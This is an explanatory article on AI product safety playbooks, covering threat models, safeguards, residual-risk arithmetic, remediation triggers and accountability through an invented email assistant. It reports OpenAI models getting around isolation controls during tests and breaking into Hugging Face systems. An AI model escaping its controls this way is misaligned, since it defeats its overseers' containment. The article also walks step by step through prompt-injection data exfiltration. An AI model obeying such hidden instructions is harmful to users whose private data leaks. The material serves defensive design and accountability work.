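# Published safety playbooks for AI products: what they contain and whether they make companies accountable

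## What is a published safety playbook for an AI product?

A safety playbook for an AI product is one or more documents in which a company explains how the product could cause harm, what the company does to prevent that harm, and what it will do when prevention fails. Most companies publish several documents that each cover part of this, under names that vary by company.

Take an assistant that reads its user's email and can also send messages and make purchases. Products of roughly this kind are already on the market. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, launched a personal agent under the name Dots in September 2026, and CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling meetings, making travel arrangements and budgeting among its jobs. (An agent is an AI system that acts through software tools, where a plain chatbot only answers.)

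The user of such an assistant wants to know what it can read, whether it can spend money without asking, and whom to contact when it orders the wrong thing. A regulator is more interested in evidence of how often attacks on the assistant succeed, how the company finds out about them, and how soon it tells anyone. A journalist needs a dated promise to compare with events. After a leak, the journalist will want to find out what the company knew at launch and whether it then kept its promise.

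### The parts of a playbook

A *threat model* is a structured account of who or what could cause harm through a product, by which steps, to whom and how badly. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives an example for the email assistant. A user tells the agent to deal with the night's messages. One of them comes from an attacker, and its text leads the agent to find the user's bank statements and send them to the attacker. This is *prompt injection*, in which an AI system wrongly obeys instructions hidden in a web page, message or file that it reads.

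The attack works on real products. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers reported to the company the year before. The email looks like a routine follow-up about a restructuring at work, but partway down it contains instructions for the recipient's "assistant tool" to extract an employee's name and address and submit them to an outside system. In testing, when the user made one particular request, the attack succeeded half the time.

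Some entries describe harm that doesn't involve an attacker. OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, which covers an earlier agent that worked through a web browser, also lists mistakes that are hard to reverse and harmful tasks that the user asks for. An email assistant can harm someone just by misreading a message and buying a non-refundable ticket.

A *safeguard* is a measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe. OpenAI's agents often ask the user to confirm before they complete a purchase or send an email, which makes a leak less likely. Users can also let the agent browse without logging in to their accounts, which limits what a successful attacker could reach. In its 2026 article, OpenAI emphasizes limiting the damage. It argues that filters meant to separate malicious text from ordinary text usually miss well-developed attacks, because spotting one is about as hard as spotting a lie.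 It compares the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to fool the worker, so it caps the refunds.

The *residual risk* is the risk that remains after all the safeguards, and for prompt injection it has been large. Using developers' own figures for major models released up to July 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found in *International AI Safety Report* that attackers given ten attempts got through about half the time. The rate had been falling, and those models are now old. But confirmation steps would have a weakness even with better models, because a person who has approved thirty harmless messages may not read the next one. For the email assistant, a useful statement of residual risk would estimate how often an attack gets past the model, the filters and the user together.

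A playbook also includes a *remediation plan*, which sets out what the company commits to doing when a safeguard fails or a new threat appears, with named roles and deadlines. Each commitment needs a *trigger*, a measurable condition that obliges the company to act. Suppose the company behind the email assistant wrote that, after one confirmed case of financial records going to a stranger, its head of security would switch off sending for all users within four hours and the company would notify the victims within two days. The confirmed case is the trigger, and anyone who later learned the times could tell whether the company had kept its word. By contrast, OpenAI wrote in 2025 that as it discovers new attacks, its teams "proactively address security vulnerabilities". This is sensible practice, but without a deadline or a trigger, it is hard to see how an outsider could show that OpenAI had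 failed to do it.

### Documents that do part of the job

"Safety playbook" is not a standard term. HackerOne, a security company, uses "playbook" quite differently in *Security for AI*, to mean a how-to guide for teams that want to test a product before they ship it. Names for the established document types also vary. Bengio and colleagues use "Frontier AI Safety Framework" for what the AI company Anthropic calls a "Responsible Scaling Policy" and OpenAI calls a "Preparedness Framework".

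Who writes each document depends on how the work is divided between developer and deployer. The *developer* trains the AI model, and the *deployer* offers a product that runs on it. OpenAI is both developer and deployer of Dots. A firm that builds its own assistant on a model rented from OpenAI is only a deployer. The table gives the usual pattern for each type of document, but individual documents depart from it.

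| Document | Author | When | Threat model | Safeguards | Remediation plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety framework | Developer | Ahead of the models it applies to, with later revisions | Yes, mainly for catastrophic harm | Yes, in general terms | In part: conditions for halting |
| System card | Developer or deployer | With a new model or product | In part: the risks under test | Yes, with test results | Little |
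| Risk report | Developer | Periodically | Yes | Yes, with residual risk | Little |
| Product safety page | Company that offers the product | Usually at launch | In outline | Yes | Little |
| Incident report | Company involved, or an outside investigator | After a failure | The one path that led to harm | Those that failed | What the company did afterwards |

A *frontier safety framework* is a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of them. The threats they cover most often are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Nine of the twelve give conditions under which the company would halt deployment, which is the beginning of a remediation plan. But most of these frameworks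 don't cover harms as small as a bank statement leaking from a mailbox, so even a careful developer's framework may offer almost nothing to the user of the email assistant.

A *system card* reports the safety tests, results and safeguards of a particular model or product. A *risk report* is a periodic argument about how much risk remains from a developer's models. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, a guide to reports on models that developers use internally, is written first for the developers' safety teams and second for regulators and auditors. Ordinary users are more likely to come across a product safety page, such as OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). That page was published on launch day and has sections on rules the user can set and on a separate check before the agent acts.

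Incident reports come last and describe what has already happened. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recounts how the company's models, during internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Such a report can show which safeguard failed, but it cannot replace a commitment that the company made beforehand.

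### Why a model's documents do not settle a product's safety

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives good reason to doubt that a thorough system card for a model is enough for a product that runs on it. The survey covers thirty widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Nearly all ran on one of three model families, OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, but what they did with those models differed a great deal.

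Readers could not learn from a GPT model's system card when a product would ask for approval before acting. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent asked for approval at checkout. HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, also used OpenAI's models for its Breeze agents, but it let business customers decide which actions needed approval. Approval was the default, though agents triggered by a database change could run in the background without it. Perplexity's Comet browser acted without further approval once the user had made a request.

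A product's tools affect its safety as much as its defaults do. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 seldom failed against injections delivered directly but failed more often when they arrived through tools and outside content. An email assistant takes in outside content all day and also holds private data, so each failure can do more harm. George Chalhoub of University College London told Fortune (2025) that prompt injection "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions", so an agent with access to someone's email or passwords can be used to steal them. Products also differ in their users, and a warning that is adequate for a company's security staff may not help someone who has never heard of prompt injection.

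A product's safety documents still depend on information in the model's documents. A deployer inherits whatever resistance to attack the developer trained into the model, and usually cannot inspect the training. OpenAI's Operator card combines the two, starting from the safety work on the underlying model, GPT-4o, and adding the risks and safeguards that came with letting it use a browser. Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific cards for only four of the thirty products they examined.

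Sometimes a company refers readers to the system card of a different product. When OpenAI launched its browser ChatGPT Atlas, Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, complained that the launch post mostly addressed prompt injection by pointing to the three-month-old system card for ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI's head of information security then gave a much fuller answer on Twitter than the launch documents had, but users who did not follow that account would have missed it.

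### Where these documents come from

Threat modelling began in software security, where engineers list what an attacker might want from a program and how the attacker could get in. OpenAI still applies one of the older techniques, source-sink analysis, to ChatGPT. Its engineers look for a source (a way for an outsider to influence the system) that connects to a sink (a capability that is dangerous in the wrong context). In the email assistant, the inbox is a source and the send button is a sink. Model documentation developed separately. Staufer and colleagues list datasheets, model cards, system cards and safety cases among the formats that researchers have proposed. Remediation lagged behind both. As late as 2024, *Building Trust*, a paper by Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues from the software company Red Hat, noted that there seemed to be no process for establishing who owns a model and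 maintains it after release. The paper suggested that AI firms adapt software firms' routines for receiving, ranking and fixing security flaws.

Some companies began publishing safety policies on their own in September 2023, and governments then turned publication into an expectation. In October 2023 the UK, which was about to host an international summit on AI safety, asked the leading developers to publish their policies. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) suggested, but did not require, that a policy include risk thresholds fixed in advance, specific measures at each threshold, an assessment of the residual risk, and a fresh assessment when a model gains tools. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four joined later. According to *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*, the signatories were to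 define the risks they judged intolerable, specify what would happen if a model came near them, and publish how they put this into practice. By December 2025 METR counted twelve published policies. Legislators have since started to include such frameworks in reporting duties, and *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes the emerging laws as treating them as "external accountability mechanisms".

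### What accountability requires

The usual definition of accountability in the study of public administration comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article by Bovens about the institutions of the European Union. It defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. By this definition, transparency is necessary for accountability but not sufficient, because a company can put a document on its website without anyone in particular examining it.

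Bovens also treats accountability as retrospective, meaning that the actor answers for what it has already done. A playbook is written beforehand, so it is better understood as the standard against which someone can later judge the company's account of its actions. Whether it can serve that purpose depends on four conditions.

The document has to be *public*, because users and journalists cannot hold a company to account for promises they have never read. Bovens does not require publication, and a regulator can hold a company to account over documents that nobody else sees.

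It also has to be *specific*, because a forum can only judge a company against a standard that some conduct would violate. In 2023 the UK government gave a usable test for thresholds, which is that several observers with the same information should agree on whether a company has met one. The four-hour deadline for the email assistant passes that test, but a promise to address problems proactively doesn't.

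*Someone outside must be able to check* what the company did, which requires Bovens's power to ask questions. Even if the company promises to switch off sending by an exact deadline, nobody outside can verify that it did so if only the company holds the logs. An auditor or a regulator with access to confidential records could do the checking instead of the public, provided that they can report what they find.

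Finally, *a breach must have a consequence*. Bovens includes this in the definition because, he argues, the possibility of sanctions, whether or not anyone imposes them, separates being held to account from merely supplying information. The consequence can be a fine, a lawsuit or something informal, such as damaging publicity. It can come from someone other than whoever finds the breach. Audit offices, for example, often lack the power to punish and leave that to parliament. Similarly, a security researcher who catches the email assistant's maker missing its deadline depends on a regulator, a court or the company's customers to act on the finding.

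## What should the threat model contain?

A playbook starts with the threat model because each safeguard addresses a particular harm, and a company can only set a trigger for an event it has thought of. *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) gives security teams four questions that fit almost any system: what they are working on, what can go wrong, what they will do about it, and whether they did a good job. Kohnfelder and Shostack (2025), in *Publish Your Threat Models!*, accept any document that answers these questions as a threat model, whatever its title.

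Questions this open can miss risks in AI products. Security engineers who ask what can go wrong tend to think of attackers and may overlook users who trust the product too much. The last question is also harder to answer because a language model can respond differently to the same input, so a passed test is weaker evidence than it would be for ordinary software. A company therefore has to break the four questions into smaller steps, which the email assistant can illustrate.

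### Describing the system and the people it could harm

Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* advises teams to describe the product as it really runs, which may differ from the simplified version in the design documents. That means writing down what outside data it takes in, how it assembles the text sent to the model, what it keeps in memory, which tools it can use, and where a person has to approve something.

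Engineers usually turn this into a diagram with trust boundaries, the lines where data passes from a less trusted part of the system to a more trusted one. No Starch Press' *AI Threats*, a textbook chapter, divides a typical AI service into three zones. The user's side gets low trust, the interface that receives requests gets medium, and the model and databases behind it get high. An email assistant doesn't fit this scheme very well. The mailbox holds the user's private data behind a password, so it looks like a high-trust zone, but anyone who knows the address can put text into it. A good description would mark every incoming message as a stranger's input.

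The description should also specify what it excludes. A company that rents its model from a developer can reasonably exclude the model's training, as long as it says so and names the developer's document that covers it.

Next, the company should list what could be harmed. Microsoft's list includes the user's safety and trust, private data, and the integrity of the system's instructions and actions. Microsoft warns that teams often protect abstract things like trust and correctness too little, although failures there do the most lasting damage. A list of assets can leave out people, so the company should separately list who could be harmed.

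Many of the people an AI product could harm will never have used it. A user's mailbox may hold a sister's account of her diagnosis, a client's draft contract and a colleague's home address. These people didn't agree to let an assistant read their messages, and they won't see the confirmation screen before the assistant forwards one. Kohnfelder and Shostack give a parallel from medicine. Only health professionals configure a wireless implant, but the patient loses privacy if it broadcasts personal data around the clock.

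The threat model should also list the sources of harm, including attackers, users and the assistant itself. A user may misuse the assistant, for instance by having it write a different scam email to each of a thousand pensioners. A vulnerable user may rely on it for help that it can't give. The assistant may make a mistake, or it may work around a restriction to finish its task, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test. Microsoft also describes accidents in which people mistake the system for an expert, use its output for something it was never meant for, or accept errors because the design makes them hard to notice.

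### What STRIDE catches

Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg wrote the STRIDE checklist of security threats at Microsoft in 1999. It is named for the initials of the six kinds of threat it covers, all of which apply to the email assistant.

| Threat | Meaning | Example in the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | A stranger writes as the user's sister |
| Tampering | Changing data without permission | An attacker alters the notes that the assistant keeps between sessions |
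| Repudiation | Denying an action when nobody can prove it | No log shows whether the user or the assistant sent a message |
| Information disclosure | Exposing data to the wrong person | Bank statements go to an outsider |
| Denial of service | Making the system unusable | Thousands of long emails use up the assistant's daily allowance |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers one should not have | A stranger's email makes the assistant send messages as the user |

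Prompt injection can fall into several of the table's categories at once. An attack may begin with spoofing, work by elevation of privilege and end in information disclosure. A team can use STRIDE to label each of these without understanding why the attack works or why it is so hard to stop.

Prompt injection may be harder to prevent than SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Developers can prevent SQL injection by making the database treat everything in the form as data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a language model has no such setting, because it receives instructions and data as one stretch of text and predicts what comes next. He concludes that it may never be possible to fully prevent prompt injection, and that a company should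 treat it as a lasting residual risk. *Taking Maestro in Stride* (2026), by the security consultancy Bishop Fox, notes that traditional threat models give each component a settled role, but an AI agent acts as a user, a service and a data pipeline at once.

STRIDE also doesn't cover harm that occurs without an attacker. If the assistant confidently misstates a tax deadline and the user believes it, no one has spoofed or tampered with anything. Shostack's *PHANTOM-B* (2026) supplements STRIDE for the parts of a product that call a language model. It lists eight problems to consider: prompt injection, hallucination, treating the model as a person, answers that nobody can explain, problems in the training data, over-reliance, missing security engineering, and bias. Engineers would still apply STRIDE to the whole system.

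### What the AI catalogues add

Larger catalogues go into more detail and suit different purposes. The best known is the top-ten list for language model applications by OWASP (2026), a non-profit that publishes security guidance. SC Media reports that the 2026 edition puts prompt injection first, disclosure of sensitive information second and excessive agency third. Excessive agency means giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than its job requires. Checking the email assistant for it means asking whether a product that sorts mail and books travel needs the power to delete messages at all, a question that a team using STRIDE can easily miss.

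ATLAS, from the American non-profit MITRE, sorts attackers' behaviour into tactics (what they want at each stage) and techniques (how they get it), with real cases. It changes quickly. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from one phase of work, a move to monthly releases, and a filter that separates emerging threats from mature ones. One technique fits the email assistant almost exactly. Arpashree's *MITRE ATLAS for Agentic AI*, a security vendor's guide, describes it as data exfiltration through a tool that the agent already has permission to use, such as an email client. The traffic looks normal from outside because the agent is allowed to use that tool.

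Both catalogues concentrate on security. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) aims to cover harmful content as well, listing 25 categories of it alongside 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 sub-techniques. According to its comparison of frameworks, neither ATLAS nor OWASP covers content safety. That gap is real, but Cisco sells security products and gave its own framework a "Yes" in every row. At least one of its ratings also looks harsh. It marks ATLAS "No" for multi-agent systems and tools, although by Arpashree's account ATLAS had gained 14 agent-focused techniques and sub-techniques two months earlier.

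More entries do not necessarily make a better threat model. The Shostack + Friends Blog reports from client work that engineers spend an afternoon with a catalogue of threats, keep finding things they already knew, and lose interest. Shostack has a competing method to promote, but the complaint is believable, and it suggests using a catalogue after the team has written down what could go wrong with its own product, to find what it missed. In the published version, the company could name the catalogue, give its date, and list the entries it dismissed, so that readers could distinguish those threats from ones it never considered.

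### Writing a pathway as a chain of events

"Prompt injection" is only a heading. To be useful, an entry has to say how the attack leads to harm, one event at a time:

1. An attacker sends the user an email with instructions hidden in the text.
2. The user asks the assistant to deal with the night's messages, and it reads the email.
3. The assistant obeys the instructions and searches the mailbox for bank statements.
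4. It drafts a message to the attacker with the statements attached.
5. The user approves the message without looking at the recipient.
6. The attacker uses the statements to impersonate the user at the bank.

Breaking any link in the chain prevents the harm, and some links are much easier to break than others. When MITRE (2026) investigated OpenClaw, an open-source agent, it mapped the attacks to ATLAS, drew them as flows and looked for chokepoints, the techniques that attackers depend on. In the chain above, an attacker can phrase the first step in endless ways, but the stolen data still has to leave the mailbox at step four, so a strict limit is better placed there than at step one.

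### The email assistant in numbers

Next the company estimates how often each pathway will end in harm and how bad the harm will be. The inputs below are invented to show the method.

Suppose the assistant carries out 2 million tasks a day, and 1 task in 100,000 involves a message with a prompt injection. That makes 20 injections a day. If the assistant obeys 2% of them, it obeys 0.4 a day, or 146 a year. If users stop 90% of those at the confirmation step, about 15 a year remain.

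The company could present 15 cases among 730 million tasks a year as about one in 50 million, which sounds negligible, or as more than one leaked mailbox a month. Microsoft warns against the common practice of multiplying likelihood by impact because a low likelihood gives teams an excuse to dismiss a severe harm. At a large enough scale, something that happens once in a million interactions can happen thousands of times a day. Microsoft advises teams to prioritize risks by severity and use likelihood to choose the kind of response.

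The threat model should describe severity separately, since the 15 cases will not be equally harmful. A leaked restaurant booking is a nuisance, but leaked bank statements may lead to fraud, and a leaked address can endanger someone who has fled a violent partner. Averaging the severity of these cases would hide the most serious one.

The inputs are much less certain than the multiplication suggests, starting with how common injections are. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) confirmed injections on about 9,600 pages among 1.2 billion web addresses, or 0.8 per 100,000. That is close to the invented figure only by coincidence, since someone who sends an email chooses the target, while a web page reaches only the people who visit it. The rate also changes over time. Google's scans of the public web showed a 32% rise in malicious injections between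 November 2025 and February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

Incident records alone are not enough to decide which threats a threat model should contain. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not have made OWASP's 2026 top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That may be true, but the count would also be low if attacks were rare.

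The company can measure how often the assistant obeys injections, but a test without failures only puts an upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose the assistant resists all 300 attacks in a test. If its true failure rate is *p* and the attacks are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the company can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. At 1%, the assistant would still obey 73 injections a year, and about 7 would get past the user. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the company would need roughly 30,000 attacks without a failure.

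The 2% figure would also be uncertain. If it came from 6 failures in 300 tests, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.7% to 4.3%. With the other inputs fixed, the final estimate would range from 5 to 31 cases a year.

Even these ranges assume that the test attacks resemble real ones, and attackers have a strong incentive to make theirs different. Grzelak, Olive and Pande, in *Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI*, a Google paper, point out that tests on a sample of inputs cannot rule out bad behaviour on a different, maliciously crafted input. An attacker who fails can also reword the email and try again. At 2% per attempt, ten independent attempts have about an 18% chance of at least one success, even if the attacker learns nothing from the failures. An attacker who finds a wording that works can then send it to everyone. If one campaign reached 100,000 users' assistants,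 the same invented rates would give 200 leaks, more than the forecast gives for thirteen years.

The 90% figure for the confirmation step could also be too high. A company might measure it by showing trial users some crude attacks, which they would easily spot. But a message that reaches the confirmation screen has already got past the model, and it may look ordinary to a person too. If users stopped only half of these messages, 73 cases a year would remain.

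The estimate is still useful because it shows that the result depends heavily on how carefully people read a confirmation screen, which the company can test and improve. Outsiders can also compare the estimate with what happens. But the company should publish the inputs and the range with it, because "about 15" on its own sounds more precise than it is.

### A pathway that resists arithmetic

Suppose a user in a mental health crisis has started to confide in the assistant, and then asks it to cancel next week's appointments, find their life insurance policy and help write affectionate letters to their family. The assistant does each task well. The tasks are ordinary individually, but together they may be preparations for suicide.

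No attacker is involved, and the assistant has made no error that a security test would detect. Microsoft's list of assets would at least lead the team to include user safety in its threat model, and its warnings about over-reliance are relevant, but the team still has to identify this particular chain of events itself.

The company would then struggle to fill in the numbers. It does not know how many of its users are in crisis, and to find out it would have to search private conversations for signs of illness. What counts as a failure is often unclear, because a reply that comforts one person may push another further into isolation. The effects can build up over weeks. The outcome happens away from the product, so the company may never hear of it, and if it does, it can't easily tell what would have happened without the assistant. Running 300 scripted conversations would be worthwhile, but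 they would not be a random sample of real crises, so the 1% bound would not apply.

Safeguards can also harm users here. If the assistant reacts to every sad message, it will interrupt people who are grieving or planning a funeral, and some of them will learn to hide what they feel. If it alerts a relative, it reveals what the user said in confidence, perhaps to the person the user is afraid of.

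The severity is beyond doubt, though, and under Microsoft's approach that puts the pathway near the top of the list. The guidance suggests escalation to a person for rare but severe failures. In the published entry, the company could describe the chain, explain what the assistant does when it detects warning signs, report how clinicians judged its replies in scripted cases (including where they disagreed), and state that it has no estimate of how often this happens. An invented probability would be worse than no estimate, since readers might take it for a measurement.

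### Matching safeguards to tests

Each pathway then needs a safeguard and a test of that safeguard. For prompt injection, David C recommends limits that don't depend on the model's judgement. He passes on a rule from a discussion between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A stranger can't send email from the user's account, so the assistant shouldn't be able to do so while it is reading a stranger's email.

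Applied strictly, this rule would stop the assistant from replying to a new client, which is one of the reasons to have an assistant. A company might adopt a weaker rule, such as forbidding attachments to new addresses unless the user approves. The threat model should record this compromise, because the residual risk comes largely from it.

Limits of this kind are also easier to test. Engineers can use ordinary software tests to check whether the program ever releases an attachment to a new address without approval, but they cannot check in the same way whether the model will recognise every malicious email. Grzelak and colleagues recommend fixed filters around a model partly for this reason. The approval step still needs a trial with real users.

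Finally, the company states the residual risk and what it left out. For example, it may not have tested attacks in Polish or attacks that arrive by calendar invitation. Kohnfelder and Shostack also want the document to keep threats that the company considers fully handled, so that readers can see what the designers anticipated. Because a threat model goes out of date, they advise reviewing it when the product gains features, after an incident, and when a new kind of attack succeeds against another company's product.

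### A weak entry and a strong one

Here is how a company might write up the leak of bank statements badly. Both this entry and the one after it are invented.

> Attackers may use malicious content to manipulate the assistant (prompt injection). We consider this unlikely. We use multiple layers of protection and continuously monitor for new threats.

Nothing in this entry is false, but it would be just as true of a careless company as of a careful one, and it doesn't tell a user what to look out for. A better entry takes more space:

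> Anyone who knows a user's email address can try to make the assistant send that user's private documents to an outsider, by emailing the user a message with hidden instructions. In a successful attack, the assistant reads the email during another task, obeys the instructions, finds financial records in the mailbox and drafts a message with the records attached. The assistant cannot send an attachment to a new address until the user approves it on a screen that shows the recipient and the file. If the user approves, nobody can recall the documents, and the harm falls on the user and anyone whose details the documents contain. In May 2026 an outside firm tried 300 attacks of 12 kinds, and the assistant obeyed 6. We then showed trial users 100 drafts like those that successful attacks produce, and they rejected 90. At 2 million tasks a day, and assuming that 1 in 100,000 carries an attack,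 we expect about 15 leaks a year. Sampling error in the first test alone puts the figure between 5 and 31, and a large attack campaign could push it far higher. We did not test attacks in calendar invitations or in languages other than English. We will repeat both tests before the assistant gains any new tool.

The main merit of this entry is that it can be proved wrong. A researcher could disprove it by getting the assistant to send a file to a new address without approval. If forty users report leaks by the autumn, either the estimate was too low or the attackers changed their methods, and the company has to explain which. What the company must then do, and how fast, belongs in the remediation plan. The entry is also more useful to users, who now know to check the recipient and the file.

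### What to withhold

The strong entry gives the pathway, the type of safeguard and the test results. It omits the text of the six attacks that worked and the settings of any filter for suspicious messages. Kohnfelder and Shostack would also remove trade secrets, staff names and links to internal bug reports, then add back enough context for an outsider to follow the rest.

Some security professionals think even a document like this reveals too much. In *Should We Publish Threat Models?*, Mavaddat argues that a threat model detailed enough to help readers is usually too sensitive to share. He thinks attackers gain little from a high-level outline, but sees danger in revealing which threats the company put first, what it assumes, and what the system does when something fails. If the company redacts those details, he expects the remaining checklist to be of little use to readers. He also worries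 that customers will mistake the designers' intentions for a guarantee of how the product behaves.

Kohnfelder and Shostack reply that security should never depend on keeping a design secret, because a determined attacker will work it out. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out this principle of security engineering, known as open design, in 1975. Kohnfelder and Shostack give the example of the Iranian nuclear site at Natanz, where secrecy did not stop the Stuxnet computer worm. If publishing part of a threat model seems dangerous, they argue, the company has probably found a real weakness and should fix it. Openness can also improve debate about a product. When Apple and Google published the risks of their system for warning people of exposure to COVID-19, they could answer critics who had been objecting to imagined designs.

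The advice to fix the weakness works less well for prompt injection, which has no complete fix, so there is a better case for keeping some things secret than there would be with ordinary software. David C's advice on monitoring suggests that the exact settings of a company's filter are among them. Attackers usually have to refine an attack through failed attempts, and a company that watches for failures may catch them while they practise. If they knew the settings, they could practise unseen on their own copy of the filter. Secrecy therefore gives the company some time, but its other safeguards still have to hold when that time runs out. Kohnfelder and Shostack accept secrecy in this supporting role. Banknote printers, for example, keep some of their anti-forgery marks secret but also use paper that a forger would find very hard to obtain.

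Mavaddat's worry about false assurance is harder to dismiss, and publishing test results with their dates and gaps stated only partly addresses it. But his dilemma looks less severe when applied to an actual entry. The strong entry would tell an attacker that the assistant asks for approval before it sends a file to a new address, which the attacker could also learn by opening an account. The test results reveal more because they confirm that some attacks work, but security researchers have said this about similar products for years. The company can give the withheld attacks and filter settings to outside reviewers under a duty of confidence, so that someone else can check whether the company reported its figures honestly.

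## What should the remediation plan commit the company to?

A company that expects about 15 leaks a year knows its safeguards will sometimes fail, so its remediation plan needs triggers, severity levels and a named person with the authority to restrict or withdraw the product. The plan should also commit the company to containing the harm, fixing the fault, testing the fix, telling the people affected, publishing an account of what happened and correcting the threat model.

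### Deployment corrections

In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) adapted the routines that security teams follow after a break-in to AI models that turn out to be dangerous after release. They had catastrophes in mind, such as a model that helps someone start a pandemic, but the method also suits incidents such as leaked bank statements. They expected tests before release to miss some dangers, partly because developers can't test every use. A model can also become more capable after release, when users find better ways to prompt it or connect it to new tools.

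They divide the work into four phases. In preparation, the company sets its triggers, builds the means to restrict the product, decides who may use them, and arranges a fallback for customers who would lose the service. During monitoring and analysis, staff watch how the model behaves and how people use it, and pass worrying cases to whoever can act on them. In execution, the company chooses and applies a restriction and informs customers and the authorities. In recovery and follow-up, it repairs the model, restores the service, and uses what it learned to improve its threat model and triggers.

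An invented case in the paper shows why preparation matters. A developer raises the number of requests that customers can make per hour, which makes its model far more useful for running autonomous agents. Journalists then discover that a political group has used such agents to destabilise a small country's government. The developer's security team already has a plan for users who stretch the model's abilities in dangerous ways, so it restores a limit on requests. Emergency services and energy companies keep full access because the developer had already put them on a list of exempt customers. Without that list, the developer might have had to choose between leaving the agents running and cutting off an ambulance service.

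The paper describes five kinds of correction, which a company can combine.

| Correction | Example in the email assistant |
|---|---|
| Restrict particular users | Suspend an account that sends scam emails to pensioners |
| Limit how often people can use the product | Cap the number of messages the assistant sends per hour |
| Restrict a capability or feature | Switch off sending to new addresses |
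| Restrict a type of use | Refuse any task that involves bank records |
| Shut the model down | Disconnect the assistant from every mailbox |

The right choice depends on how the harm happens. An hourly cap would slow a spammer but would not prevent a leak, because the attacker needs only one message. Suspending accounts wouldn't help either, since the attackers write from outside and the account holders are the victims. Switching off the assistant's ability to email new addresses would stop the leak at the point where data leaves the mailbox. Users could still have the assistant sort their mail, draft replies and write to people they already know.

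Corrections only work while the company controls access to the model. O'Brien and colleagues exclude models that anyone can download, because the developer can't take back the copies. A deployer that rents its model can switch off features of its own product, but it can't retrain the model, and it loses the whole product if the developer shuts the model down. Its plan should name a contact at the developer and say what the product will do if the model becomes unavailable.

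### How much risk calls for a response

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to choose the numbers for a trigger, drawing on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The company starts with a *risk tolerance*, a level of risk it commits not to exceed. It then picks two measures. A *key risk indicator*, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks, stands in for the size of the danger. A *key control indicator*, such as how often the safeguards contain an attack, stands in for how well they work. Once the company has fixed its risk tolerance, each level of the risk indicator requires a minimum level of the control indicator.

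Suppose the maker of the email assistant decides to tolerate 24 leaks a year. Its risk indicator is *R*, the number of injections the assistant obeys in a year, and its control indicator is *C*, the share of the resulting drafts that users reject. The number of leaks a year is then *R* × (1 − *C*). To keep this at 24 or below, *C* must be at least 1 − 24/*R*.

| Injections obeyed per year | Share of drafts users must reject | Leaks per year if they reject 90% |
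|---|---|---|
| 146 (the forecast in the threat model) | 84% | 15 |
| 365 | 93% | 37 |
| 3,650 | 99.3% | 365 |
| 73,000 | 99.97% | 7,300 |

When users reject 90%, the company stays within its tolerance if the assistant obeys at most 240 injections a year, or 20 a month. Above that, it needs a better safeguard. In the bottom row, no confirmation screen would be good enough, because people don't read that carefully. Campos and colleagues argue that a developer that can't reach the required level of control must pause development until it can. For a product already in use, the equivalent is to switch off the dangerous feature.

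Campos and colleagues think regulators should ideally set the tolerance through a democratic process. In aviation, the US regulator requires catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. In early 2025, Campos and colleagues knew of no AI developer that had explicitly set such a tolerance. Developers were setting one implicitly through their choice of safeguards, and most outsiders could not tell what it was.

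A company that refuses to say how many leaks it accepts still accepts some, and its users can't judge whether it accepts too many. Companies would understandably rather not publish a number, because "We accept 24 leaks a year" would make a bad headline and a victim's lawyer would quote it.

### From an attack to a deadline

Now suppose an attacker finds a wording that works unusually well and sends 500 hostile messages a day to the assistant's users. The assistant obeys 40% of them, or 200. Users stop 90% of the resulting drafts at the confirmation step, so 20 attacks succeed each day, more than the company had expected in a year.

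If the company contains the attack four hours after it begins, there will be about 3 victims. If it takes three days, there will be 60. If users stop only half of the drafts, the figures rise to about 17 and 300.

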